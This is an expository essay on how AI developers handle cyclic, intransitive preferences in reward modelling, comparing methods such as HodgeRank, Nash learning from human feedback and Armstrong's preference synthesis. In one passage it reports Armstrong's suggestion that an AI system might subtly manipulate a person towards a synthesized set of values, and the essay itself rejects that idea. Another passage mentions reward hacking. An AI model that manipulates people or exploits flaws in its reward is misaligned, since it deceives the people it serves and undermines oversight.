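The cyclic part can also show where a ranking fails. Jiang and colleagues imagine a large group of gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group of foods to the first. The cycles are local, so the ranking is reliable for foods that are far apart in it but not for those close together. Other cycles appear only in loops of more than three options, when nobody has compared enough of the pairs in between. HodgeRank separates the two kinds. With three options and judgements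 on every pair, all inconsistency is local.

The result also depends on how developers measure strength of preference. Log odds give lopsided majorities extra influence, and a unanimous vote has infinite log odds, so developers have to cap it. If they use the difference in vote shares instead, HodgeRank ranks the answers by total wins, a version of the Borda count voting method. The order stays the same in this example, but the Borda count and Kemeny's method can produce very different rankings. A theorem by Saari and Merlin, which Jiang and colleagues quote, guarantees only that each method ranks the other's winner above the other's loser.

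Jiang and colleagues write that cycles may be an inherent feature of the data, whether it comes from a group or from one person, whereas defenders of averaging assume that the discarded part is error. Least squares finds the nearest scores, but Jiang and colleagues don't argue that people should abandon what those scores omit. Huang and colleagues keep the cyclic part in the model instead.

### niplav's seven criteria

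Voting theorists often compare methods by listing desirable properties and proving which methods have them. The pseudonymous writer niplav (2023) does this for procedures that make inconsistent preferences consistent. The standard of consistency comes from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice, which niplav adopts for convenience rather than out of conviction. When options involve no chance, this standard requires preferences to be complete and transitive.

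niplav's study compares two methods. One minimises graph-edit distance, the number of comparisons that someone has to add or delete to reach a complete ranking. Reversing a comparison counts as two edits. The deletions always form a smallest possible feedback arc set, so this is close to Kemeny's method without the vote counts. The other method applies HodgeRank to the same comparisons, all with equal strength.

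| Criterion | Graph-edit distance | HodgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| Every consistent ranking is a possible result | Yes | Yes |
| Rankings that are already consistent stay the same | Yes | Yes |
| The running time grows only polynomially | No, the problem is NP-hard | Yes |
| There is always a single result | No | Yes, if ties are allowed |
| The number of results grows only polynomially | No | Yes, if ties are allowed |
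| Every consistent part survives in at least one result | No | No |
| If every option in one group beats every option in another, the first group stays on top | Yes | Conjectured |

niplav tested the conjecture in the last row on every set of comparisons among up to five options, and on random samples with up to 13, without finding an exception.

The sixth criterion concerns people whose preferences are inconsistent only in places, such as someone with consistent preferences among fruits and among dairy products, but not among foods in general. It seems reasonable that at least one result of a repair should keep her ranking of fruits. Graph-edit distance sometimes reverses a consistent part in every result, although in niplav's tests it preserved such parts more often on average than HodgeRank did.

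niplav proves that no method can meet this criterion and always return a manageable number of results. The proof stacks many separate three-option cycles on top of one another, so that everything in a higher cycle beats everything in a lower one. A largest consistent part contains one comparison from each cycle. With k cycles there are 3ᵏ such parts. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three comparisons in any cycle, so it can contain at most 2ᵏ of the parts. Covering all of them takes at least (3/2)ᵏ rankings. Ten cycles need at least 58 and twenty need more than 3,300. Since a program needs time to write out each ranking, the criterion also conflicts with polynomial running time.

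The conflict seems less worrying for an AI developer than the proof might suggest, because a chatbot needs one ranking to choose an answer, and thousands of rankings that together preserve everything would not help it choose. But the proof shows that a method with a single result has to discard some consistent preferences, and counting edits doesn't identify which ones matter most.

In the three-answer example, if we ignore the vote counts and keep only the majority verdicts, reversing any one of the three restores consistency. Graph-edit distance therefore returns three tied rankings, A‑B‑C, B‑C‑A and C‑A‑B, while HodgeRank gives all three answers the same score. In an earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, niplav also asks whether adding a preference is a bigger change than removing one. Commenters on the draft suggested giving different edits different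 penalties, and consulting people's preferences about their own preferences. Either would supply a principle for choosing among the edits, which the distance alone does not.

### Removing cycles from AI judges' verdicts

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers, and these AI judges also produce cycles. Liu and colleagues gave judges four answers to each prompt and found cycles for 5.0% of prompts with GPT‑5.2 and 8.2% with DeepSeek‑V3.2. Tossing a coin for every pair would produce cycles for 62.5% of prompts. The rate rises with the number of answers, because four answers contain only four triples, while ten contain 120. In *Language Model Preference Evaluation with Multiple Weak Evaluators*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had GPT‑4o compare ten answers to each problem. Its verdicts contained a cycle for 64% of the programming problems in one benchmark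 and 38% of the mathematics problems in another.

Hu and colleagues combine several judges. They add up the judges' verdicts on each pair, remove a light feedback arc set with a fast approximate method, and rank each answer by how many others it beats directly or through a chain. In their main test, three small models judged ten answers from a larger model, and the procedure picked one answer per question. The table gives average scores over five benchmarks:

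| Judges | Cycles left in | Cycles removed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3‑8B | 52.04 | 53.33 |
| Mistral‑7B | 52.73 | 53.61 |
| Qwen2‑7B | 52.25 | 53.54 |
| All three combined | 54.87 | 56.05 |

Removing cycles helped every time, by about one point. Combining the judges helped more. Even with the cycles left in, the combined judges scored about two points higher than the best single judge.

Their theorem supports the same conclusion. It assumes that a true ordering exists, possibly one that leaves some pairs unranked, and that each judge independently reverses a true comparison with a probability below one half. The chance of failing to recover the true comparisons then shrinks exponentially as the number of judges grows. With enough judges, the majority is already right on each of these pairs, so most of the accuracy comes from averaging. Independence is also doubtful for AI judges, since models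 with similar training may well share biases.

Liu and colleagues remove cycles during reinforcement learning itself. For each prompt, the model in training writes several answers and a judge compares every pair. A greedy procedure then builds a ranking by moving unbeaten answers to the front and winless answers to the back. When neither kind remains, it picks the answer with the most wins minus losses. It then deletes any verdict that contradicts the ranking, and each answer's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining verdicts.

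They trained Qwen3‑14B this way on 1,000 user queries. Its score on the Arena‑Hard benchmark rose from 49.1 to 52.9, compared with 52.0 for rewards based on Elo ratings, a chess rating system closely related to Bradley–Terry. The scores for the two methods each have an uncertainty of about 1.1 points, so the difference between them could be chance. The method did well more consistently across all seven measures, with an average rank of 1.3 against 3.0 for the runner-up. But most of the improvement over the untrained model came from training on the judge's verdicts in any form, rather than from this particular method.

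In a third study, *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) cleaned the data used to train an AI judge, because they suspected that low-quality training data makes judges less transitive. They had Qwen2.5‑Max compare answers from 14 language models, showing it each pair in both orders, and counted a pair as tied if the order changed the verdict. Then they looked for groups of answers in which a chain of preferences leads from every member to every other. Within each group, they ranked the answers by number of wins and discarded every verdict that disagreed with the ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

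A smaller judge trained on the cleaned data was more consistent than one trained on all the data. The share of answers that were part of cycles fell from 64.28% to 50.50%, but agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6%. If the discarded verdicts had mostly been mistakes about what people prefer, agreement would probably have risen more.

Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues justify their deletions with models of random error, while Yu and colleagues rely on their hypothesis about data quality. None of these justifications helps when three answers form a single cycle with one verdict per pair, because each answer has one win and one loss. Yu and colleagues' rule treats all three pairs as ties and discards every verdict, much like severe consolidation. Liu and colleagues' procedure has to put one answer first, although the verdicts don't favour any of them. It gives that answer a reward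 of 1 and another a reward of −1, so the model learns a preference that comes from how the program breaks ties.

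## Keeping the cycle: models of intransitive preference

A cycle among three answers doesn't always contain a mistake. When it doesn't, repairing it replaces a true statement about the judges with a false one. We can instead keep all three comparisons in the value model and change how the chatbot decides, so that it can choose an answer without first ranking them all.

### A majority cycle with no mistake in it

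In Condorcet's paradox, three people with consistent rankings produce a majority cycle. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) uses an example of this kind to argue that a reward model may be unable to represent a group's preferences even if every member is consistent. If two of the three people prefer C to A and a developer removes the cycle by reversing that majority preference, the model wrongly implies that most of them prefer A to C. More data would not help, because the three people would give the same answers again.

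The same goes for the three-answer example if the counts come from 100 people with consistent rankings. Fifty-five of them really do prefer C to A, but Kemeny's ranking puts A first.

Developers use reward models to predict which of two answers people will prefer, as well as to choose between answers, and for one pair in every such cycle the prediction will be wrong. Defenders of repair could therefore justify a ranking as a device for choosing, but not as a description of people's preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) argues that standard training treats judges as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. When people really disagree, fitting one reward model amounts to holding a vote under a rule that the developer has chosen without saying so.

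### Comparing two answers at a time

The simplest model that can represent a cycle is a pairwise model, which reads a prompt and two answers together and returns the probability that people prefer the first. It doesn't score answers individually, so its predictions don't have to fit a single ranking. But it needs 4,950 evaluations to compare every pair among 100 answers, whereas a reward model can score them all in 100. The order of the two answers can also affect the prediction, even if developers shuffle the order during training.

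Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, describe a cheaper design, the General Preference Model. It reads each answer once and turns it into a vector, a short list of numbers. A fixed formula then compares any two vectors. If each answer gets two numbers, the log odds that people prefer A to B are

s(A≻B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

Swapping A and B only changes the sign, so the predicted preference no longer depends on their order. If the second number is 1 for every answer, the formula reduces to a₁ − b₁, the score difference used in the Bradley–Terry model. If the vectors of three answers instead point in evenly spaced directions around a circle, each answer beats the next and the last beats the first.

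In the three-answer example, the vectors A = (1.39, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (−0.41, −0.145) reproduce all three log odds, which no set of scores can do. Larger models sum the formula over several pairs of numbers, and Zhang and colleagues prove that with enough pairs they can represent any set of log odds.

To test this, they built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates answers on honesty, helpfulness, truthfulness and instruction-following. They changed the criterion from one pair to the next, so that each answer beat another on some criterion. Their model correctly predicted 100% of the comparisons in all four test sets, and a Bradley–Terry model predicted 50–63%. They compare the Bradley–Terry result to random guessing, but any ranking can match at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle, so the highest score that model could get was 67%. No person or group held these preferences,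 so the test shows only that their model can learn a cycle.

On ordinary data the advantage is smaller. RewardBench tests whether a model prefers the better of two answers. Zhang and colleagues raised the average score from 74.9% to 82.3% with a small base model, Gemma‑2B, and from 90.6% to 91.9% with the larger Llama‑3.1‑8B. When Huang and colleagues retrained both kinds of model on Gemma‑2B, the gap was only 1.2 points, from 79.8% to 81.0%.

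Zhang and colleagues also used the models to train chatbots. Those trained with the vector model won more comparisons against GPT‑4 Turbo, but they wrote longer answers. After an adjustment for length, the Bradley–Terry chatbots did better in the last round of all four set-ups.

### A policy that no other policy beats

A model that keeps the cycle still has to lead to an answer. A policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Munos and colleagues write P(π≻π′) for the chance that a judge prefers an answer drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′. Nash learning from human feedback then chooses

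π* = arg max_π min_π′ P(π≻π′)

One picks the policy that does best against its own strongest rival. This is a game between two players who each choose a policy, and the solution is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither could gain by switching. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that one exists. Because the players have the same options, the equilibrium policy wins at least half the time, on average, against any rival.

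Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. According to Halpern and colleagues, Kreweras introduced it and Fishburn developed it. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes how it changes the goal of alignment from maximising a hidden utility function to finding a policy that no other policy dominates.

### The three answers as a game

The three-answer example makes a small game of this kind, although the calculation is an illustration and not a published result. A beats B by 60 votes, B beats C by 20, and C beats A by 10. Any policy that always gives the same answer therefore loses to some other answer. A mixture is safe only if it at least draws with each answer:

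- A beats B by 60 and loses to C by 10, so holding A to a draw takes six parts of C for every part of B.
- B beats C by 20 and loses to A by 60, so holding B to a draw takes three parts of C for every part of A.
- C beats A by 10 and loses to B by 20, so holding C to a draw takes two parts of A for every part of B.

The only mixture that fits gives A with probability 2/9, B with probability 1/9 and C with probability 6/9.

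C gets the most weight even though its majority is the narrowest. Any mixture that includes B risks losing to A, and only C beats A. Because C beats A so narrowly, the mixture needs a lot of C to offset that risk. In any three-way cycle, each answer's share is proportional to the margin between the other two, so C's large share comes from A's large win over B.

The lottery improves the worst case only slightly. A policy that always gave A would win 45% of comparisons with its strongest rival, C, and the lottery raises this to 50%.

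The lottery also does worse than A when we count first and last choices. In the population of 100 consistent people described earlier, A is the favourite of 45 and the last choice of 20. The lottery would, on average, give about 36 people their favourite and about 36 their last choice. Nash learning can't correct for this because it uses only the pairwise votes, which don't determine how many people rank each answer first or last.

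Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium reflects a divided public better than a reward model does. In their example, each of three groups has a preference on only one pair of the responses X, Y and Z, and is indifferent on the other pairs. The first group prefers Y to X, the second X to Z, and the third Z to Y. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the public, ordinary RLHF always gives X, because X has a slightly higher reward. The equilibrium gives X and Y 35% of the time each and Z 30%. If the first group grows to about 37% and the others shrink equally, RLHF always gives Y, while the equilibrium's shares change by only a few points.

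That smoothness holds only while the cycle exists. In the three-answer example, if six of the 55 judges who preferred C to A changed their minds, A would beat both other answers, and its share would jump from 22% to 100%. Even if the public were evenly divided between C and A, a majority as large as C's would arise fairly often by chance, so the lottery depends on the least certain of the three results.

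A firmer advantage of the equilibrium is that it doesn't change with the number of judgements each pair receives, as long as the percentages stay the same. Munos and colleagues prove that when Bradley–Terry scores can't reproduce the preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on how often each answer appears in the data. Suppose the developers collected 1,000 judgements on B and C instead of 100, and 60% still favoured B. The Bradley–Terry ranking would change from A, C, B to A, B, C, even though no percentage had changed.

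### Training towards the equilibrium

A language model can write far too many answers to solve the game by listing them. Munos and colleagues instead have the model play against a version of itself. For each prompt, it writes one answer with its current policy and another with a blend of its current and original policies. A pairwise preference model compares the two, and the result is the reward. A penalty limits how far the policy drifts from the original. Munos and colleagues prove that this penalty makes the equilibrium unique, and that an idealised version of the method approaches it without storing every past policy.

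In their experiment, the language model PaLM 2 judged text summaries. It preferred summaries from one of the blended versions to those from RLHF in 59.8% of comparisons, and summaries from the version that played only against its current self in 48.9%. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is better, since the two relied on different learned models.

A simulation in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) compares the approaches on a population whose preferences contain no cycle. Two voters rank the options R, G, B from best to worst, and three rank them B, R, G. RLHF chose R almost every time, and a method based on maximal lotteries chose B, which beats each of the others by three votes to two. Whether B is the better result depends on what one wants from a vote, since two voters rank B last and everyone ranks R first or second. Halpern and colleagues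 describe RLHF's tendency to favour compromises like R as a preference for breadth of acceptability.

Researchers have since extended the approach. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) applies the same game to diffusion models, a type of AI best known for generating images. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) uses the equilibrium to evaluate AI agents when no single agent beats all the others.

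### Separating the ranking from the cycle

The vector model can fail to represent an answer that is better than everything in a cycle. With two numbers per answer, an answer beats only those whose vectors lie within half a turn of its own in one direction. The vectors in a cycle surround the centre, so no answer can beat them all. Huang and colleagues prove that more numbers per answer solve this for some cycles but that no fixed count is enough for all of them.

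Their remedy, published in May 2026, is the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model. It adds an ordinary reward to the vector formula:

log odds of A over B = [r(A) − r(B)] + cyclic score of A against B

The cyclic score is bounded, so an answer with a high enough reward beats every member of a cycle. The split resembles HodgeRank's, but this model uses the cyclic part in its predictions, whereas HodgeRank reports it. One language model produces the reward, the vector and a setting for the strength of the cyclic part on each prompt. Training fits all three together to ordinary comparisons.

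Huang and colleagues first tested the hybrid model on artificial cycles of three answers made from UltraFeedback, with a fourth answer that beat all three. The hybrid learned to recognise the best answer faster than a vector model with four numbers per answer, and reached higher final accuracy. A vector model with two numbers per answer failed to learn the cycle.

They then trained all three kinds of model on a dataset of about 80,000 preference comparisons and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the best of four answers. The table gives the best average accuracy for each kind:

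| Base model | Bradley–Terry | Vector model | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma‑2B | 55.93% | 56.40% | 57.63% |
| Llama‑3.1‑8B | 70.10% | 70.08% | 70.95% |

These gains are small. Removing one component of the hybrid's design raised the average by 0.58 points in one test, so some of the differences may be noise. Huang and colleagues emphasise the hybrid's results on questions with several equally good answers, where it scored 74.51% with Llama against 73.53% for both rivals. The scores in that category fit a set of 102 questions, in which case the hybrid would have got just one more question right than each rival.

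The separation is also incomplete. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the part they call cyclic may therefore contain some of the ranking.

For chatbot training, they introduced Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). In each of three rounds, the chatbot writes five answers to every prompt, and training makes an answer more likely the more often it beats the others. Existing self-play training (SPPO) uses the same preference model throughout. DSPPO changes the weights of the two parts:

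| Round | Weight of the reward | Weight of the cyclic part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

They trained a Llama chatbot with 8 billion parameters and had GPT models judge its answers on three benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2.0 reports a win rate in per cent, adjusted for length, Arena-Hard reports an unadjusted win rate, and MT-Bench scores conversations out of ten. Each cell below gives two results from after round three, the first with a preference model built on Gemma‑2B and the second with one built on Llama‑3.1‑8B.

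| Preference model and method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 33.13 | 29.9 | 8.07 |
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.08 / 40.56 | 40.9 / 43.7 | 8.08 / 7.99 |
| Vector model, SPPO | 40.25 / 41.14 | 42.1 / 41.2 | 7.70 / 7.55 |
| Hybrid, SPPO | 43.00 / 40.62 | 43.6 / 44.6 | 8.11 / 8.21 |
| Hybrid, DSPPO | 44.75 / 41.90 | 46.8 / 44.7 | 8.24 / 7.86 |

The full method came first in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, it scored below both Bradley–Terry and the chatbot without further training. It also helped a stronger chatbot, Gemma‑2‑9B, which reached 52.20% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 48.79% for Bradley–Terry training. To check the AI judges, a human annotator compared 500 pairs of answers and agreed with GPT‑4o‑mini on 442.

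It is less clear that the cycles caused the improvement. The schedule gives the cyclic part no weight in the first round and less than a third of the reward's weight in the last. With the Llama preference model, equal weights throughout scored 40.62% on AlpacaEval 2.0, and the reverse schedule, which starts with the cyclic part alone, scored 38.66%. Huang and colleagues interpret this as a reason to teach the ranking first and the cycles later. The results fit equally well with a simpler explanation, that the cyclic part contributes little on these benchmarks. None of the benchmarks tests whether a chatbot handles a real disagreement better.

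### Random answers, no ranking and harder audits

Under the 2/9, 1/9, 6/9 lottery, a patient who asked the medical question twice would get different answers about half the time. Chatbots already vary their wording at random, but the lottery would vary the substance of the advice by design.

Halpern and colleagues reply that the lottery randomises only when it has to. If one answer beats all the others, the lottery always picks it. If none does, any fixed choice breaks the cycle somewhere, and the lottery at least shows that the disagreement is unresolved. But its probabilities don't reflect how many people are on each side. C is the favourite of 35 people in the population of 100, yet the lottery gives it a 67% chance.

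The lottery also doesn't match answers to the people who want them. If the chatbot showed both A and C and let each person choose, 80 of the 100 people would get their favourite. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) states the half-win guarantee only against rivals that give a single output, so it doesn't show that the lottery would do as well as a chatbot that offers a choice.

A second reply is that Nash learning has a better worst-case guarantee than RLHF for people's average welfare. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem about the ratio of the best possible average benefit to the average a policy achieves when developers see only comparisons. The theorem assumes that each judge has private rewards and chooses by the Bradley–Terry formula. Let η measure how reliably judges pick the answer they value more. When η is large, the ratio for RLHF can be about η or more in the worst case.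 With one comparison per judge, no method can guarantee a ratio below about η/2, and Nash learning attains that limit. This is a good reason to prefer Nash learning when developers know nothing else about people's values, but a worst-case guarantee doesn't imply a better result in a typical case.

Giving up the ranking also has practical drawbacks. If a clinic won't let the chatbot use answer C, the developers can't just move to the next answer on a list. The lottery's probabilities can't serve as that list, because B has the smallest share but beats C, which has the largest. The developers have to solve the game again, and without C the solution is to always use A.

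Halpern and colleagues point out that the lottery is more stable than a reward model in one respect. When an answer has an exact copy, the chatbot gives the two combined as often as it would give the answer alone, whereas near-copies can change the scores that Bradley–Terry training gives to unrelated answers. But the lottery's stability holds only for exact copies, and language models mostly produce paraphrases.

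Auditing also becomes harder. An auditor can sort answers by a reward model's score and read those at the top, but under a pairwise model, how good an answer looks depends on which answer it is compared with. The auditor also learns little about the chatbot's policy from one response, and would need about 300 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing an answer that the policy gives 1% of the time.

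The equilibrium does give auditors a different test, since training fell short if any rival policy wins more than half its comparisons. Huang and colleagues also argue that separating the reward from the cyclic part makes a model easier to interpret, though their measurements suggest that the two parts overlap. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a monitor that adjusts the weights of the vector's dimensions during training to suppress reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in its reward. This may keep the model from exploiting those flaws, but it doesn't help explain to a patient why she got answer C and the next patient got A.

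## Asking the person which judgement to change

Someone whose judgements form a three-way cycle may be able to resolve it herself by looking at her comparisons side by side and deciding which one she no longer agrees with. Developers can ask her directly, or try to predict her answer from her meta-preferences, which are preferences about her own preferences. For example, someone who enjoys gossip but wishes she didn't has a meta-preference. Amartya Sen modelled such wishes as rankings of preference orderings.

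### Armstrong's synthesis

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong published a research agenda for turning one person's conflicting preferences into a single utility function, which gives every possible situation a number. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) describes the approach as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, in which an AI system works out what someone wants. People supply the assumptions, and the system does most of the inferring.

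It needs those assumptions because behaviour alone can't reveal preferences. Someone who loses at chess may have wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and played well. Armstrong therefore looks for preferences in people's mental models of the world. In the *Ultra-simplified research agenda*, he argues that an AI system needs a human theory of mind, which people use instinctively to guess what others think and want, and that its designers will have to build this in deliberately.

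The synthesis has five main steps:

1. Collect partial preferences. A partial preference compares situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and ignores everything else.
2. Give each one a weight for how strongly the person holds it. Preferences about very unfamiliar situations, such as a world with conscious plants, get less weight because ordinary concepts may not apply there.
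3. Group similar partial preferences and extend them to all situations. A fear of mugging might become a general aversion to violence and theft.
4. Use meta-preferences to adjust the weights. If someone wishes she were more generous, her generous preferences count for more.
5. Put everything on a common scale and add up the weighted scores.

Each meta-preference may affect only those below it in an ordering, so none can raise its own weight. Meta-preferences also don't automatically take priority, so a vague wish to follow some moral code need not override a strong love for a particular person. Some meta-preferences are about the synthesis method itself. If a philosopher wanted her higher-order wishes to count for more, the synthesis would combine her other preferences differently.

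The method also corrects for false beliefs. Suppose someone wants to date a man because she wrongly thinks it would make her happy and respected. The synthesis keeps her preferences for happiness and respect and steers her away from him.

People have only a few of their preferences in mind at any moment. To find the rest, Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions or events that bring a preference to mind without putting the person in an unusual mental state. For example, if explorers found a living tribe of Neanderthals, should the tribe have human rights? Each hypothetical has to be the first one the person has faced in some period, perhaps a week, so that earlier ones can't influence the reaction. Nobody can be asked thousands of questions that far apart, so in practice the AI system would have to estimate most of the reactions using a model of the person.

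### What happens to a cycle

Like a reward model, the finished utility function can't contain a cycle. In an invented example, a judge rates a chatbot's three answers to a medical question on clarity, accuracy and kindness, but decides each pair by whichever quality differs most. She picks A over B for clarity, B over C for accuracy and C over A for kindness. These choices form a cycle, and her meta-preferences can determine the ranking that replaces it.

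| Answer | Clarity | Accuracy | Kindness | Total with equal weights | Total with accuracy doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

With equal weights, the answers tie. If she wishes she cared more about accuracy and the synthesis doubles accuracy's weight, the ranking becomes B, A, C. That keeps her preference for B over C and reverses her other two, although reversing one would have been enough to end the cycle. The synthesis applies her reason to every pair, as ranked criteria do, rather than making the smallest change.

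Armstrong gives a general wish to be consistent as an example of a meta-preference, but it would not have helped her, because every ranking satisfies it. He also considers more specific meta-preferences. If she would always resolve a particular contradiction the same way when asked about it, her answer can determine how to resolve it, at least if she holds that answer firmly and the conflicting preferences weakly.

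The result depends heavily on the weights and the common scale, and Armstrong leaves open several ways of setting them. For preferences about what sort of person she is, he suggests replacing the sum with a formula closer to taking the lowest score, so that a large gain in one respect can't easily make up for a loss in another. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he applies the procedure to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, and writes that the exercise made him suspect there is a cleaner way to combine them.

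### Objections to the synthesis

When Armstrong published his ideas online, one reader asked whether a hypothetical question reveals a preference or makes the person invent one, which she then defends to seem consistent. Armstrong expects a bit of both. He replied that later rationalising doesn't affect his method, because the AI system estimates her first reactions without putting every question to her. He also expects different wordings of a question to produce contradictory reactions, and thinks the pattern of contradictions is informative. The synthesis would still have to assign a weight to each wording.

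Another reader said he values the existence of happy conscious beings but can't tell which physical systems are conscious. He doubted that standard machine learning could extend this preference to all situations. Armstrong agreed that it can't yet, but said the difficulty belongs to the earlier stage of working out what a person's concepts refer to.

A deeper disagreement was about people's authority over their own values. One critic argued that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that even reasonable people's meta-preferences may lead to incompatible conclusions, which can't all be right if there are moral truths. Armstrong answered that if people have terrible meta-preferences, he would give more weight to their ordinary preferences, and that different people might have different moral truths. With the first reply he gives up part of the original idea, because a designer now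 decides when someone's wishes about her own values are too bad to count. He also accepts that a bigoted person's utility function will be bigoted.

Armstrong pointed out that people tend to reject values simply because someone else assigns them. If an AI system told a person what she really prefers, she would probably disagree. He suggested involving her in constructing the model of her values. He also said that if the designers were confident the result was safe, they might want the system to subtly manipulate her towards it. A reader asked why the system shouldn't just let her change the result, and warned that people who discovered the manipulation would trust the system less. The reader seems right, because a method that manipulates someone into accepting its answer no longer lets her settle the conflict.

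### Which value is wiser?

Asking people to check their own answers can't remove every cycle. If the counts in the three-answer example came from 100 people with consistent rankings, none of them would find anything to correct. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had people judge one another's values instead.

They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing and considers part of living well. Someone picking a restaurant to reconnect with an old friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second check reflects a value. In their study, GPT‑4 interviewed each participant about how a chatbot should answer a difficult question, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, and summarised the result on a "values card".

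A person considers one value wiser than another in a given context if, once she has learned to choose by the first, she no longer needs the second. The wiser value may clarify what mattered about the other, or balance it against further concerns. The researchers had GPT‑4 write stories about fictional people who moved from one value to another. Each participant read three stories and answered whether the person had become wiser, or chose "not sure". If a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow between the two values for that context. They call the result a moral graph.

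In one story about parenting, someone switches from trying to instil discipline to trying to spark curiosity, after realising that both were meant to give a sense of achievement and that curiosity does this better. Participants agreed that the change was wiser when dealing with motivation. They did not rank curiosity against a healthy family environment, since each matters in its own way. The graph can therefore leave some pairs of values unranked, which a reward model can't do.

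It can also handle conflicting principles without deleting either. In the earlier example, telling a patient the truth would distress her. People might agree that it is wiser to tell her at a pace she can bear than to follow either principle alone. Consolidation could not have produced this principle, because it only removes commitments.

The researchers recruited a representative sample of 500 Americans, who typically took 15 minutes to take part. Their moral graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. When the researchers showed participants where their own value had ended up, 89% thought its place was fair. The researchers picked the best values for each context using PageRank, an algorithm designed to rank web pages. It gives a value more credit for arrows from highly rated values, so if people judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A, the support for A also helps D. As more judgements came in,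 the most common value among people who had had or considered an abortion rose in this ranking, although it slipped slightly in a simple count of votes.

PageRank counts indirect support, which assumes that judgements of wisdom are at least roughly transitive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that their process "has no answer" for cycles. They expect cycles on questions where one side can win only if the other loses, and suggest training separate models for different groups or using another method, such as voting. They found only one small cycle, and ignored its arrows.

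The graph has only one cycle, but a fuller graph might contain many more. A cycle requires a complete loop of arrows, and the 100 arrows connect fewer than 3% of the 3,570 pairs that the 85 values form. GPT‑4 also selected pairs in which one value could plausibly be a wiser version of the other.

### Showing people their own contradictions

Economists have tested the direct approach on choices about money. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to choose between hypothetical retirement investments, and 237 of them repeated the exercise two to four weeks later. If a student's choices formed a cycle, the researchers told her on screen that they couldn't work out how to rank the options. She could rank them herself or tick a box to decline.

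The students who attended both sessions revised 72.9% of their 591 cycles. Cycles appeared in 38.1% of the cases where they were possible at first, and in 5.3% by the end of the second session. Part of this drop is due to the form of the question, which required students to give each option a different rank. Anyone who answered therefore removed the cycle, even if she thought the options were equally good.

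Those who declined usually had no settled preference. They gave "I don't know" as their reason 45.6% of the time, said the options were equally good 15.0% of the time, and said they were too hard to rank 13.8% of the time. Not everyone found cycles absurd, since 54% of the returning students said before making their choices that they could imagine having cyclic preferences about three game-show prizes.

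The students also made new cycles after correcting the old ones. Out of a possible three, the average number per student fell from 1.1 to 0.1 during the first session, but rose back to 0.8 at the start of the second, when most students faced different sums of money. By the end of that session it was 0.2. A developer who repairs a value model this way should expect new judgements to produce new cycles. However, there is some evidence that the revisions brought out stable preferences, since the students' revised choices in the two sessions agreed 72.2% of the time, compared with 68.1% for their initial choices.

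These students could change their choices, but the cycle screen did not ask whether they accepted transitivity. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, also let people give up the principle. First, 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, decided which rules they wanted used to make choices for them. Under transitivity, for example, someone who chose blue over orange and orange over green would automatically get blue rather than green. They then made 33 choices between lotteries. Finally, they saw each rule they had accepted next to any choices that broke it, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither. Every stage could affect how much they earned.

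Of the participants, 83% accepted transitivity, but 43% of those who accepted it then broke it. To check whether people would accept any rule, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered reversed versions. Reversed transitivity says that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer C to A, which is a cycle. Only 11% accepted it. The table shows what people did about their violations. In the remaining cases, they changed both the rule and the choices, or changed the choices without making them fit the rule.

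| Rule | Violations | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Changed neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |
| Reversed transitivity | 22 | 0% | 50% | 23% |

When people resolved a conflict between their choices and a standard rule, they mostly kept the rule and changed the choices. With the reversed rules, they more often did the opposite, so they weren't simply obeying any rule they had accepted. But they left more than a third of conflicts with the standard rules unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of this, since people left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, though a difference that size could be due to chance.

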